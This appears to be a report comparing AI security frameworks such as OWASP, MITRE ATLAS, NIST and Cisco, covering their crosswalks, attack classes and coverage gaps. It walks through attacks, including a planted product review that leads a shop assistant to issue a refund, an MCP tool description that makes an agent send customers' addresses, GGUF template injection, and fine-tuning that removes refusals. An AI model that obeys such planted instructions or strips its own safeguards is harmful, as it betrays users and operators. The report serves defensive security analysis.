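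Most of these matches are what NIST calls "supports" relations, because they are meant to show which controls help with a risk. The files for ATLAS and for known software flaws are exceptions, because those catalogues list attacks and weaknesses. The other frameworks include ISO/IEC 27001, the EU AI Act, and rules for payment cards and industrial control systems. The shop could start with the payment-card file, which has audit guidance for agents that can reach payment systems.

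Visitors to the project's website can also tick the frameworks their company has implemented and see its gaps within a minute. The result depends on what "implemented" means. The shop might tick ISO/IEC 27001 because it controls what its staff can access, even if it has never applied those controls to the assistant. OWASP lets users upload results from testing tools as a check.

The September version has four lists, one more than the April version, and ten more risks. OWASP doesn't name the four lists on the tool's page, but says they cover LLM, agentic and data security risks.

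### The appendix, AIUC-1 and NIST

In the 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10, each entry had its own links to other frameworks. Invicti reports that in 2026 OWASP replaced these with a single appendix that maps the entries to stated versions of nine frameworks. Three are MITRE's: ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, a catalogue of common software weaknesses. Two are NIST's, the AI RMF and AI 600-1, and one is the CSA's AI Controls Matrix. The other three are OWASP's: its agentic list, its data security list and a system for scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities.

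The meaning of a match in the appendix depends on what the matched framework contains. A match with ATLAS identifies a way to carry out an attack, one with CWE identifies a flaw that makes an attack possible, and one with the AI Controls Matrix identifies a safeguard.

The appendix doesn't replace the online crosswalk, because it includes no ISO standard. An organization with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would have to look up its controls online. But in April the online crosswalk had no files for ATT&CK, AI 600-1 or the AI Controls Matrix. Neither the appendix nor the April crosswalk included NIST AI 100-2. That omission is harder to explain than the others, because AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on AI and has more in common with OWASP's lists than the AI RMF does.

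OWASP describes its AIUC-1 crosswalk as bidirectional. A buyer concerned about Agent Goal Hijack can look up the AIUC-1 requirements that address it, and a company with an AIUC-1 certificate can look up the agentic risks that each requirement helps with. The April version of the online crosswalk also had an AIUC-1 file for the agentic list, so OWASP has mapped these two documents to each other twice. An auditor who uses both mappings should check that they agree.

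NIST's crosswalks to ISO standards compare documents that are more alike. An outcome in the AI RMF and a requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 both describe what an organisation should do, so they can overlap or even be equivalent, unlike a risk and a control. These crosswalks can save a manager from duplicating paperwork, but they are of little use to a tester because outcomes such as Measure 2.7 are too general.

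### Cisco's single scheme

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, has tried to cover AI security and safety in one framework. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, argue that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the problem. Their framework divides 19 attacker goals, called objectives, into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. They leave out the exact steps of each attack because these change too quickly to catalogue.

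One subtechnique, Trusted Agent Spoofing, covers an attacker who registers a malicious tool under the same name as a genuine one but with higher priority. When the shop's assistant tries to look up an order, it calls the attacker's tool instead. This would fall under ASI04 in OWASP's agentic list, together with every other kind of poisoned or fake component.

The framework also has separate lists of 14 threats to MCP and 22 threats to the AI supply chain, both of which Cisco has mapped to the main scheme. The framework covers harmful content as well as attacks, and 25 of its 112 subtechniques are categories of output, such as hate speech, profanity and unauthorised legal advice. These categories affect any comparison of its size with that of ATLAS.

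Chang and colleagues make several criticisms of the other frameworks:

- ATLAS depends on documented attacks, has gaps on harmful content and on systems of several agents, and doesn't prescribe controls.
- The AI RMF lacks the detail that security staff need for everyday threat modelling.
- OWASP's lists stop at ten risks and say little about how an attack appears in practice.
- Guidelines from AI companies often suit only their own products, and outsiders can't check much of the method behind them.

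Most of these descriptions are fair, although some of the limits, such as OWASP's ten entries, are deliberate. The complaint about controls also applies to Cisco's own framework, whose first release doesn't fully map attacks to controls.

The researchers' ratings are less convincing than their criticisms. They rated five sets of documents on seven dimensions, including supply chain, multi-agent systems and content safety. Cisco's framework got a "Yes" on all seven. ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists got one "Yes" each, and the AI companies' guidelines got none. Several of the dimensions are also design principles of Cisco's framework, so a high score was likely. The paper gives no criteria for telling a "Partial" from a "Yes" or a "No".

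At least one rating was also too harsh. In December 2025, ATLAS got a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, when "Partial" would have been more accurate. A month earlier, MITRE had added a technique covering prompt injections triggered by a user's action or an event, often in an agent. Its description of how attackers move through an AI environment already named agents as valuable targets.

Cisco has a commercial interest in these comparisons, since a security vendor benefits when customers describe their problems in its terms. Its scheme can still be useful to people who don't buy from Cisco. For example, it divides attacks on the protocols that connect agents and tools into six subtechniques, including replayed messages and clashing names, while OWASP's agentic list covers forged, altered and replayed messages in one entry, ASI07.

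### Tracing indirect prompt injection

Suppose again that someone plants a product review with an instruction for the shop's assistant to send a refund to a stranger. When a customer asks about the product a week later, the assistant retrieves the review and issues the refund. The table lists the closest entry in each of eight documents and compares its meaning with that of indirect prompt injection.

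| Document | Closest entry | Match |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, Indirect | Equal |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection, under generative AI | Equal |
| Cisco's framework | AITech-1.2, Indirect Prompt Injection | Equal for text, uncertain for images and audio |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection | Partial: the entry also includes direct injection |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Partial: applies when the injection changes an agent's goal |
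| OWASP data security list | DSGAI04, on poisoning | Partial: applies when the attacker corrupts stored data |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Information Security | Partial: the entry also includes many other attacks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.5.2, on impact assessment | Procedural |

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines AML.T0051.001, Indirect, as injection through a separate channel that feeds the model, such as "text or multimedia pulled from databases or websites". The other two forms of AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection, are Direct, in which the attacker uses the model personally, and Triggered, in which a user's action or an event sets off the injection. The review could count as both Indirect and Triggered, because the instruction came from stored text and the customer's question set it off.

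MITRE also rates each technique's maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Prompt injection as a whole and its direct form both have the highest rating, Realized, but the indirect form is only Demonstrated. A crosswalk that stops at AML.T0051 would therefore lead the shop to the wrong rating for the attack in the review.

Even an exact match with AML.T0051.001 covers only one step of the attack, when the model reads the review. Posting the review is a separate technique, AML.T0093. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes it as placing malicious text where an AI system will read it later, and notes that the text may stay there a long time and affect many users. When the assistant issues the refund, the attacker is using AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation, and the lost money is AML.T0048.000, Financial Harm. The shop could act at several of these steps,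 for instance by screening reviews or having staff approve refunds, but it may consider only one if its crosswalk lists only AML.T0051.001.

MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, connects attacks to defences through the digital objects both involve, such as files and network traffic. The D3FEND page for this technique, MITRE's *Indirect*, lists no such objects yet, so a reader can't use it to get from the attack to a defence.

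OWASP's LLM list is much less specific. A single entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, covers direct and indirect injection, jailbreaking, and accidents in which an ordinary user's input changes the model's behaviour. MITRE defines prompt injection as something an adversary does and has a separate technique for jailbreaks. That technique, AML.T0054, also covers changes to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In OWASP's 2026 edition, fine-tuning a model to remove its safety behaviour comes under LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning, so AML.T0054 matches more than one OWASP entry.

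Because LLM01 is broad, a company can think it has tested more than it has. If a tester only types attacks into the shop's chat window, the shop could record LLM01 as tested even though nobody has checked what the assistant does with a malicious review.

ASI01 applies to the example because the assistant has a refund tool and the review gives it a new goal. DSGAI04 overlaps with ASI01 and LLM01 because the attacker has corrupted data that the assistant looks up. OWASP's April crosswalk linked one stage of a test suite to all three. A company that counted them as separate problems would overstate the number of attacks it had tested.

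The two NIST documents differ from each other as much as ATLAS differs from the OWASP list. AI 100-2 treats indirect prompt injection as its own class of attack. It sorts attacks by the attacker's objective, such as disrupting a service or leaking data, so the same method can appear under more than one objective. AI 600-1 covers indirect prompt injection only as a small part of Information Security, and the links from there to Measure 2.7 lead to a general instruction to evaluate security.

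ISO/IEC 42001 has the weakest match. OWASP's April crosswalk maps all ten agentic risks to control A.5.2, under which an organisation sets up a process for assessing the impact of its AI systems. A careful assessment of the shop's assistant might consider malicious reviews, but the shop could have such a process and never think of them. The simplest measure of coverage counts any match, so this control alone would cover 100% of the list, without showing which attacks the shop had examined.

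Cisco's AITech-1.2 has the same name as the attack but may not cover the same cases. The paper's appendix lists it without a definition and has a separate technique, AITech-1.4, for injection through images, audio and video. If the attacker hides the instruction in a photo attached to the review, ATLAS still classes the attack as AML.T0051.001, but under Cisco's scheme it might be AITech-1.4 or both techniques. A table that marks AML.T0051.001 and AITech-1.2 as equal would not show this difference.

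### How crosswalks go out of date

OWASP's April description of its online crosswalk gives the number of frameworks as 17 in the one-line summary, 20 in the introduction and 23 in the table of source lists, but the crosswalk's files cover 24 different frameworks. The 17 is probably left over from an earlier version. The 20 are the frameworks in a table of those mapped to all three OWASP lists, although that table omits a catalogue of software weaknesses that also has a file for each list. The 23 is the number of files for each of the LLM and agentic lists.

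These discrepancies don't affect any of the matches, but they make it hard to tell how much the crosswalk has grown. The September total of 25 could mean that OWASP had added one framework or eight, depending on which April figure is used.

A new edition of a framework can make more of a crosswalk out of date. The April crosswalk used the 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10. OWASP replaced that edition on 3 August, and only the first two entries kept their numbers.

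| Identifier | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
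| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

For example, the April crosswalk linked a test of how much an attacker can find out about a system to LLM07, which was then System Prompt Leakage. LLM07 is now Misinformation, so a reader who looks up the number can fairly easily notice the mistake. But a company might also have matched LLM04 to a control on checking where training data comes from, because LLM04 used to be Data and Model Poisoning. LLM04 is now Supply Chain, where the same control looks reasonable, so a reader may not realise that the match is out of date.

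Respan warns that the new numbering also affects test suites and security questionnaires, and provides a table for translating old identifiers. Translating the identifiers does not account for changes in scope, however. Prompt Injection is still LLM01, but according to Invicti, OWASP expanded it in 2026 to cover instructions hidden in images, audio or video. An organization that screens only text might have judged its control a good match for the old entry, but the same control only partly matches the new one.

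OWASP doesn't state on the online crosswalk's page which edition of the LLM list the September version uses, so users should check before relying on a number. Updating the crosswalk takes a lot of work. In April the LLM list had files for 23 frameworks, so a change to the list means reviewing 230 combinations of a risk and a framework. Software monitors the project's sources every week and can detect a new edition, but someone still has to decide whether the old matches hold.

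OWASP's appendix deals with this by stating the version of each framework it uses, so readers can see what OWASP compared and check whether a newer version exists. But the stated versions can soon go out of date. MITRE last edited its entry on agents' use of tools on 31 July 2026, three days before OWASP published the appendix. ISO standards change less often, but they can cause the same problem. ISO/IEC 27090, which deals directly with attacks on AI, came out in October, about six weeks after the online crosswalk, so OWASP could have mapped only a draft of it in September.

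Identifiers can even change meaning within one document. In the main text of Cisco's paper, AITech-1.3 is Multi-Agent Prompt Injection, but in the appendix it is Goal Manipulation. OB-005 is System Manipulation in the text and Persistence in the appendix. Chang and colleagues suggest companies use OB-005 when working out what the EU AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requires. A company that looked up OB-005 in the appendix would find attacks on an agent's memory and configuration, which are only some of the ways to manipulate a system.

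## Which attack classes known from research are missing from the frameworks?

A crosswalk can't reveal an attack that both of its documents lack, so finding such gaps requires checking the frameworks against the research on attacks. In their survey *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) did this for NIST AI 100-2 and MITRE ATLAS. They found no entry in ATLAS for attribute inference, property inference, prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning or Rowhammer, and no entry in NIST's taxonomy for adversarial fine-tuning or code injection.

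### How the survey sorts attacks

Kiribuchi and colleagues collected attack descriptions from NIST, MITRE, OWASP, a guideline on AI quality and academic surveys, and added some from five recent research papers. They placed each attack on a diagram of a typical AI system, from training to everyday use, and grouped attacks that work in similar ways into eleven types. One of these, gathering information about the training data, has six subtypes.

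NIST sorts attacks by system type and objective, so its entries for Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs describe the same attack, and model poisoning has three identifiers. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort by technical method instead. They count jailbreaks as prompt injection because an attacker achieves a jailbreak by injecting a prompt. This makes their list shorter, but it doesn't show which attacks cause a particular harm, so they provide a second table that links eleven kinds of harm to attacks.

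The survey leaves out conventional attacks, such as breaking into a server to copy a model. It also leaves out federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The table condenses the survey's two comparisons and uses the entry names that were current at the time.

| Attack | What the attacker does | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Copies a model by questioning it | Model Extraction | Extract ML Model |
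| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Membership Inference | Infer Training Data Membership |
| Attribute inference | Works out a missing detail of a known person's record | Reconstruction | None |
| Property inference | Learns a general fact about the training data | Property Inference | None |
| Model inversion | Recreates a typical example of a category | Reconstruction | Invert ML Model |
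| Data reconstruction | Rebuilds specific training examples from a model's internals or outputs | Reconstruction | Invert ML Model |
| Data extraction | Gets a model to repeat memorised training data | Data Extraction | LLM Data Leakage |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a model or its training program | Model Poisoning | Several, including Poison ML Model |
| Data poisoning | Plants harmful examples in the training data | Five entries | Several, including Poison Training Data |
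| Evasion | Alters an input so that a model misjudges it | Evasion, Black-box Evasion | Evade ML Model and two others |
| Energy-latency | Sends inputs that take unusual amounts of computing | Energy-latency | Cost Harvesting, Craft Adversarial Data |
| Prompt stealing | Works out a prompt from the image it produced | Data Extraction | None |
| Prompt injection | Gets a model to follow planted instructions | Six entries | Four entries, including LLM Jailbreak |
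| Code injection | Hides a program in a model file | None | Unsafe ML Artifacts, Inject Payload |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Retrains a model to undo its safeguards or recover data | None | None |
| Rowhammer | Changes bits in the memory that holds a model | Model Extraction | None |

Counting the six subtypes separately gives 16 classes. NIST has a match for 14 of them (88%) and ATLAS for 11 (69%). Counting only the eleven main types, NIST has a match for 82% and ATLAS for 73%, so the difference between them shrinks by about half.

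Some of the matches are also loose. NIST's Data Extraction entry is matched to both getting a model to repeat its training data and working out someone's prompt from a picture, although the two attacks have different victims and steal different information. Rowhammer is matched to NIST's Model Extraction entry, which covers only stealing a model, but Kiribuchi and colleagues explain that an attacker can also use Rowhammer to make a model malfunction.

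The choice of attacks also affected the result. The five recent papers that the team added from its own reading are all about code injection, adversarial fine-tuning or Rowhammer, and both of NIST's gaps are in classes that came from those papers. These attacks are real, but a team that had read five other papers might have found different gaps.

### The attacks missing from ATLAS

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of someone's record uses the model to work out the rest. Suppose the shop offers credit and trains a model on past borrowers. An attacker who knows a borrower's age and postcode from social media could try different incomes and see which one makes the model respond as it does to records it was trained on. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the example of inferring a person's genotype. The attack exposes people in the training data, who may not know that the model exists.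 Developers can reduce the risk by preventing the model from memorising its examples, or by using differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much a model reveals about any one record.

Property inference attacks try to learn something about the training dataset as a whole. A competitor might want to know whether most of the shop's borrowers are over 60. It first trains many models of its own, some on data with that property and some on data without it. It then trains another model to tell the two groups apart from their internal numbers, and uses it to classify the shop's model. In the studies that Kiribuchi and colleagues cite, the attacker needs access to the target model's internals, so the main risk is to organisations that publish their models or give copies to partners. One proposed defence is to add noisy data to the training set.

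Prompt stealing mainly affects people who make images with AI. Some of them sell their prompts, because a carefully worded prompt can reproduce a distinctive style. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe an attack that uses two models, one to caption the picture's subject and the other to pick out keywords for its style and details. The caption and keywords together form a prompt close to the original, which the attacker can reuse without paying. The attacker needs only the finished picture, not access to the system that made it. Artists can add invisible changes to an image that confuse the two models, but a determined attacker may partly overcome this defense.

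Adversarial fine-tuning uses further training, an ordinary way of customising a model, to defeat its safeguards. It can reverse the training that makes language models refuse harmful requests, and researchers have done this easily with models that anyone can download. Fine-tuning on a small set of well-chosen examples can also make a model much more likely to leak private information from its earlier training. For this second attack, Kiribuchi and colleagues list access to a fine-tuning function as the only capability the attacker needs. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models are therefore exposed even if they keep the model files secret. Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend controlling who can use the function and monitoring how the model behaves afterwards.

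Rowhammer exploits a weakness in memory chips, which store bits in rows of tiny cells. Reading one row repeatedly can cause electrical interference that flips bits in the rows next to it. If those rows hold a model's weights or the code that runs it, an attacker can corrupt the model without permission to change it, and a single flipped bit can do serious damage. The DeepSteal attack used bit flips to recover part of a model's weights. FrameFlip used them to corrupt the code that runs neural networks, which ruined the results without requiring much knowledge of the model.

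A Rowhammer attacker needs to run software on the same physical memory as the model, so the attack is mostly a concern for cloud companies and others who share hardware between customers. The shop rents its model, so it could do little to prevent an attack. Defences include memory with better error correction and software that places data at unpredictable locations.

### Code injection and NIST's taxonomy

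ATLAS covers code injection, but NIST's numbered entries don't. This attack is closer to ordinary malware. Some model file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. An attacker can upload such a file to a public library for people to download. MITRE (2024) describes how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid ransomware inside ResNet18, a widely used model for recognising images. The attack works on any kind of model because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

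Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend safer formats such as GGUF, ONNX and Safetensors, which they describe as containing only a model's weights and architecture. That advice is now incomplete for GGUF, because a GGUF file can also contain the template that arranges the system prompt and the user's message before the model reads them. An attacker who edits the template can add hidden instructions to every later request without changing the weights. MITRE added this technique in July 2026 as Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003). A company that has moved from pickle to GGUF has addressed the attack through pickle files but may not know about this one.

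### Which gaps have closed?

The survey's comparison with ATLAS was slightly out of date when it came out in June 2025. It includes RAG Poisoning, which MITRE added on 12 March, but not Embed Malware, added on 9 April. MITRE has since revised many entries. The table compares the five classes with the July 2026 version of ATLAS, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy and the 2026 OWASP LLM list. The NIST column relies on Kiribuchi and colleagues' matches.

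| Attack | ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP LLM Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Partial: AML.T0024.001 | Partial: Reconstruction | Partial: LLM02, for language models |
| Property inference | Yes, inside AML.T0024.000 | Yes: Property Inference | Partial: LLM02, for language models |
| Prompt stealing | No clear match | Loose: Data Extraction | No clear match |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Yes for removing safeguards, unclear for recovering data | No | Yes for removing safeguards: LLM05 |
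| Rowhammer | No clear match | Partial: Model Extraction, for theft only | No |

Coverage of adversarial fine-tuning has changed the most. MITRE's entry on jailbreaking, AML.T0054, now includes fine-tuning a model to refuse less often, editing it directly, attaching small add-ons called adapters, and removing its guardrails. The entry cites a paper from January 2026, so MITRE has revised it since the survey.

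Part of the gap remains for attackers who are customers of a fine-tuning service. AML.T0054 limits these changes to open models and to attackers with full access to a closed one, and such a customer has neither. AML.T0018.000, Poison AI Model, might apply because it mentions further fine-tuning, but it covers changing a model's behaviour, not recovering private training data. AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage, covers recovering that data but describes only attacks that use prompts.

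Property inference now appears in the description of AML.T0024.000, Infer Training Data Membership, which covers attackers who infer "global characteristics of the data". MITRE gives the date of an entry's latest edit but not what changed, so the phrase may already have been there in 2025. If it was, Kiribuchi and colleagues either overlooked it or didn't count it as a match. ATLAS covers attribute inference less clearly. The description of AML.T0024.001, Invert AI Model, includes attackers reconstructing "sensitive features", but not starting from a partly known record.

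The other two gaps appear to be open. AML.T0056, Extract LLM System Prompt, covers attackers who trick the model into revealing its instructions or read them from a configuration file. Despite the similar name, it doesn't cover prompt stealing by someone who has only a picture. AML.T0010.000, Hardware, is about tampering with the supply of chips, so it doesn't cover Rowhammer, which works on genuine, untampered chips.

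*Framework Mappings*, an online index of research, sorts papers under the entries of several frameworks. It lists a study of prompt stealing from text-to-image models under System Prompt Leakage in OWASP's 2025 list, but a developer who followed that entry's advice on system prompts would do nothing to protect an artist whose pictures are already public. Counting this match as coverage because the names are similar would miss the gap. The index's matches also need checking because several of its ATLAS identifiers are wrong. For example, it gives AML.T0048 as Prompt Injection when it is External Harms.

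MITRE has also improved some matches by splitting a broad entry. The survey matched energy-latency attacks to Cost Harvesting and Craft Adversarial Data, neither of which was specific to them. In March 2026 MITRE divided Cost Harvesting into three forms, including Resource-Intensive Queries, which names sponge examples, inputs designed to waste a model's computing power. A company can now record limits on the number of requests separately from limits on the work that one request can cause.

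### Do other surveys find the same gaps?

Few surveys could confirm or contradict these results, because most academic surveys don't compare their lists of attacks with the frameworks. Kiribuchi and colleagues looked at surveys of attacks on language models and on older kinds of AI, and found that they were written for researchers and made no explicit comparison with NIST AI 100-2 or ATLAS.

Existing comparisons point to different gaps. Cisco's complaints about ATLAS, for instance, concerned harmful content and multi-agent systems. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow et al., 2025) uses more than 1,200 records of AI failures to sort vulnerabilities into 29 groups. It says that ATLAS and the OWASP LLM list offer "only partial visibility" of threats to AI. Its main complaint, however, is that organisations have no common way to score and compare risks, and it names no missing attack class to support this.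 It also describes NIST's AI RMF as having four functions in some passages and five in another, which is a reason to be careful with its account of other frameworks.

None of the five gaps therefore has a second, independent comparison to support it. This matters most for property inference, where two people could read the same ATLAS entry and disagree about whether it covers the attack, and less for Rowhammer, where an entry on the supply of chips clearly describes something else.

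The survey also has gaps, so a framework could match every class in it and still miss an attack. For example, ATLAS has included Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060) since March 2025. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register one of the invented names and put malware there. This technique fits none of the survey's eleven types because the attacker doesn't interfere with the model.

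### Why are these classes missing?

Readers usually have to infer the reason for a gap from the framework's purpose and from what else its publisher has included. Four explanations are plausible, and some gaps have more than one.

| Likely cause | Gaps it might explain |
|---|---|
| Merged into a broad entry | Attribute and property inference in ATLAS; both, for language models, in OWASP's LLM02 |
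| Outside the framework's scope | Rowhammer in the OWASP list; prompt stealing in ATLAS and the OWASP list; code injection in NIST's taxonomy |
| Judged impractical | Rowhammer in ATLAS |
| Too new | Adversarial fine-tuning in NIST's taxonomy and, in 2025, in ATLAS |

Merging attacks into one entry does little harm if the same defences work against all of them. Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend much the same measures against attribute inference as against membership inference, so a company that has protected itself against one already has most of the defences it needs against the other. Property inference fits less well, because differential privacy hides whether one particular borrower was in the shop's data, but a competitor may still learn that most borrowers are over 60. A team that reads only the title of AML.T0024.000 could protect individual records and never consider what the dataset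 reveals as a whole.

Merging adversarial fine-tuning with jailbreaking is riskier. The usual defences against jailbreak prompts, such as filtering user input, don't stop someone from retraining a model. If the shop tests its assistant with a thousand jailbreak prompts, it can fairly say it has tested for AML.T0054, but it still won't know how easily its own fine-tuning on customer chats could weaken the model's refusals.

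Scope plausibly explains some of the OWASP gaps. Users of the LLM list build applications, and many rent a model from a company that chooses the hardware. The list also covers only language models, which excludes a credit model trained on tables of numbers. Code injection may fall outside NIST's scope because the attacker exploits a file format rather than the way a model learns. But Kiribuchi and colleagues note that NIST's taxonomy includes supply chain attacks, and a malicious file from a public library seems to belong there. Their table lists only numbered entries, so a class that NIST discussed without numbering it would look like a gap.

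The ATLAS gaps are harder to defend in this way. Rowhammer's being a general attack on computers would be a reasonable ground for leaving it to other catalogues if MITRE hadn't already added many conventional techniques to ATLAS, including phishing, stealing passwords from an operating system and taking remote control of a computer. In April 2026, MITRE also added Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001), in which criminals use a cloned voice or face to deceive people. That technique arguably isn't an attack on an AI system, so it is hard to exclude prompt stealing on the ground that the attacker only studies a picture.

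ATLAS accepts techniques that have worked only in research, so impracticality doesn't explain much of the absence of Rowhammer attacks either. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) calls this grade "Feasible", and both Resource-Intensive Queries and the entry on the supply of chips have it. DeepSteal and FrameFlip would qualify by the same standard, even though using Rowhammer is much more difficult than typing a prompt because the attacker has to get software onto the right machine and then flip useful bits.

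The newness of the research only partly explains the missing entries on fine-tuning. *Framework Mappings* dates a well-known study of how fine-tuning undoes safety training to 2023, roughly two years before the survey. NIST had time to include it in its 2025 edition, which draws on more than 400 references according to Kiribuchi and colleagues. The study of prompt stealing dates from 2024, so newness might have explained its absence from ATLAS in 2025 but no longer does.

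### Does a framework need to be complete?

OWASP can answer that a list of ten is meant to rank risks, not include them all. Readers can infer from Rowhammer's absence that they probably have at least ten more urgent problems, which is true for the shop. Adding every attack that researchers have demonstrated would make the list less useful for deciding what to fix first.

This is a good defence of the list, but not of every use people make of it. An auditor who treats the Top 10 as a minimum standard can ask whether a company has dealt with the ten risks, but can't conclude that it has dealt with the known attacks. Broad entries also make the ranking less informative. Data and Model Poisoning is fifth on the 2026 list, but the entry combines poisoned training data, poisoned documents and adversarial fine-tuning, so a company can't tell whether fine-tuning alone would have ranked higher or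 lower.

The argument that a ranked list of ten must leave some attacks out doesn't apply to ATLAS, which has no ranking and no fixed length. According to MITRE, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 subtechniques in September 2025, and it has grown since. Rowhammer could be added without removing anything else. NIST's taxonomy isn't limited to ten entries either, and if it has no term for adversarial fine-tuning, people can't rely on it for a common one.

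MITRE could defend its omissions differently, because ATLAS draws on "real-world attack observations and realistic demonstrations", according to *MITRE ATLAS*, Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry for the catalogue. Such a catalogue can be broad without containing every idea in the research literature, and users benefit when each technique has a documented example. This would justify leaving out an attack that exists only in theory, but it is a weak reason to leave out Rowhammer, which researchers have carried out against real models.

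A simpler explanation may be that ATLAS expands in the areas where outsiders contribute. MITRE wrote its September 2025 techniques for agents with Zenity, a company that specialises in securing them, and took a new case study from a user's submission. If nobody with an interest in memory chips has offered similar help, Rowhammer could be missing even though nobody decided to exclude it. A cloud company that uses ATLAS to plan its defences would have to learn about Rowhammer elsewhere and add it to the plan.

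## Which deployment layers and kinds of system are covered least?

Sorting the frameworks' entries by deployment layer and kind of system shows that robots and industrial systems have the weakest coverage, and that hardware is the least covered layer for most kinds of system. A framework can include an attack class but describe it for only one kind of system. For example, OWASP's LLM and agentic lists both cover poisoned data, but OWASP wrote neither for fraud detectors that check card payments.

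### Layers and systems compared

The table draws on ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2, the OWASP LLM and agentic lists, Cisco's framework, and MCP-38, a list of threats to the Model Context Protocol. "Named" means at least one of these documents describes an attack on that layer in that kind of system. "Thin" means the entries are very general or cover only a small part of the layer. A dash means such systems don't usually have the layer. The application layer is the software around the model, such as the shop's chat page.

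| Kind of system | Hardware | Model | Data and retrieval | Application | Tool protocol | Identity and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application | Thin | Named | Named | Named | – | Named |
| Retrieval system | Thin | Named | Named | Named | – | Named |
| Single agent | Thin | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Several agents | Thin | Thin | Thin | Named | Named | Named |
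| Image and audio models | Thin | Named | Thin | Named | – | Thin |
| Older predictive models | Thin | Named | Named | Thin | – | Thin |
| Robots and industrial systems | Thin | Thin | Thin | No clear entry | No clear entry | No clear entry |

These ratings are judgements about the wording of entries and don't count case studies. A rating of "No clear entry" is tentative, since a broad entry might still apply. "Named" is a low standard because it requires only one clear entry.

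Retrieval systems have some of the most detailed entries. MITRE (2026) lists separate ATLAS techniques for finding out which sources a system searches (AML.T0064), planting documents in them (AML.T0070) and collecting passwords that staff have left in internal documents (AML.T0082). In another technique, AML.T0071, the attacker hides text in an ordinary document, and the model mistakes that text for a separate search result. Monitoring tools may miss the false result, and the system's operator can't delete it directly because it isn't a separate document.

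MITRE also labels ATLAS techniques by platform. The labels include Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise, the last of which is mostly for conventional attacks on an organisation. These four don't distinguish a chat application from a retrieval system, or one agent from several, and none is specific to robots.

The labels in MITRE ATLAS also need checking. In June 2026 MITRE added AML.T0091.001, Web Session Cookie, in which an attacker uses a stolen cookie to get into an account without a password. The description mentions chat histories, agent control panels and customer support systems, but the only label is Predictive AI. Filtering ATLAS for agentic techniques would therefore miss it.

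### Hardware

The ATLAS entry on the hardware supply chain, AML.T0010.000, is only two sentences long and doesn't cover attacks such as Rowhammer. MITRE labels it for predictive, generative and agentic AI, so a count of labels would show hardware as covered for all three.

This gap matters to cloud companies and to anyone whose model runs inside a product. An attacker can buy a camera or a delivery robot and take it apart at home, which is much harder with a server in a guarded data centre.

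### The tool protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, so the frameworks have had less time to cover it than most other parts of an AI system. An MCP server sends the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The model chooses a tool by reading this text, which the protocol doesn't check. Suppose a courier's server offers a shop's assistant a tool for tracking parcels. Whoever controls that server could add an instruction to the tool's description to include the customer's home address in every request. The assistant might comply, although nobody has changed the shop's code.

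Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, argue that existing frameworks don't describe such attacks precisely enough. They list 38 threats, which they derived in four steps:

1. They divided MCP into four surfaces: the prompts that ask a user for approval, the client software, the message protocol and the server. For each one they asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust.
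2. They compared each possible failure with the 2025 OWASP LLM list, the OWASP agentic list and ATT&CK, then with a benchmark of 12 MCP attacks and earlier academic taxonomies. They merged failures that shared a cause and a surface, and split those that needed different defences.
3. They kept a threat only if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, either in a laboratory or in a real system. The evidence came from a database of software flaws, security advisories, published demonstrations and reports about public directories of MCP servers.
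4. They sorted the remaining 38 threats into five groups according to the kind of defence each one needs.

| Group | What the attacker exploits | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation and poisoning | The model chooses tools by reading free text | Check and clean the tools' names and descriptions |
| Prompt injection and boundary breaking | The protocol doesn't separate instructions from fetched data | Isolate outside content before the model uses it |
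| Identity, trust and supply chain | Servers don't have to prove who they are or that their tools are unchanged | Signatures, authentication and secure coding |
| Access control and logic drift | An agent with broad permissions can drift from the user's goal | Enforce rules while the agent runs |
| Data exfiltration and resource abuse | An agent can combine data from several tools or get stuck in a costly loop | Monitor data flows and set quotas |

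Grouping threats by defence helps engineers, who can fix several at once. The evidence requirement keeps out purely speculative threats, but it also excludes plausible attacks that nobody has tried yet, which is a limitation for such a new protocol.

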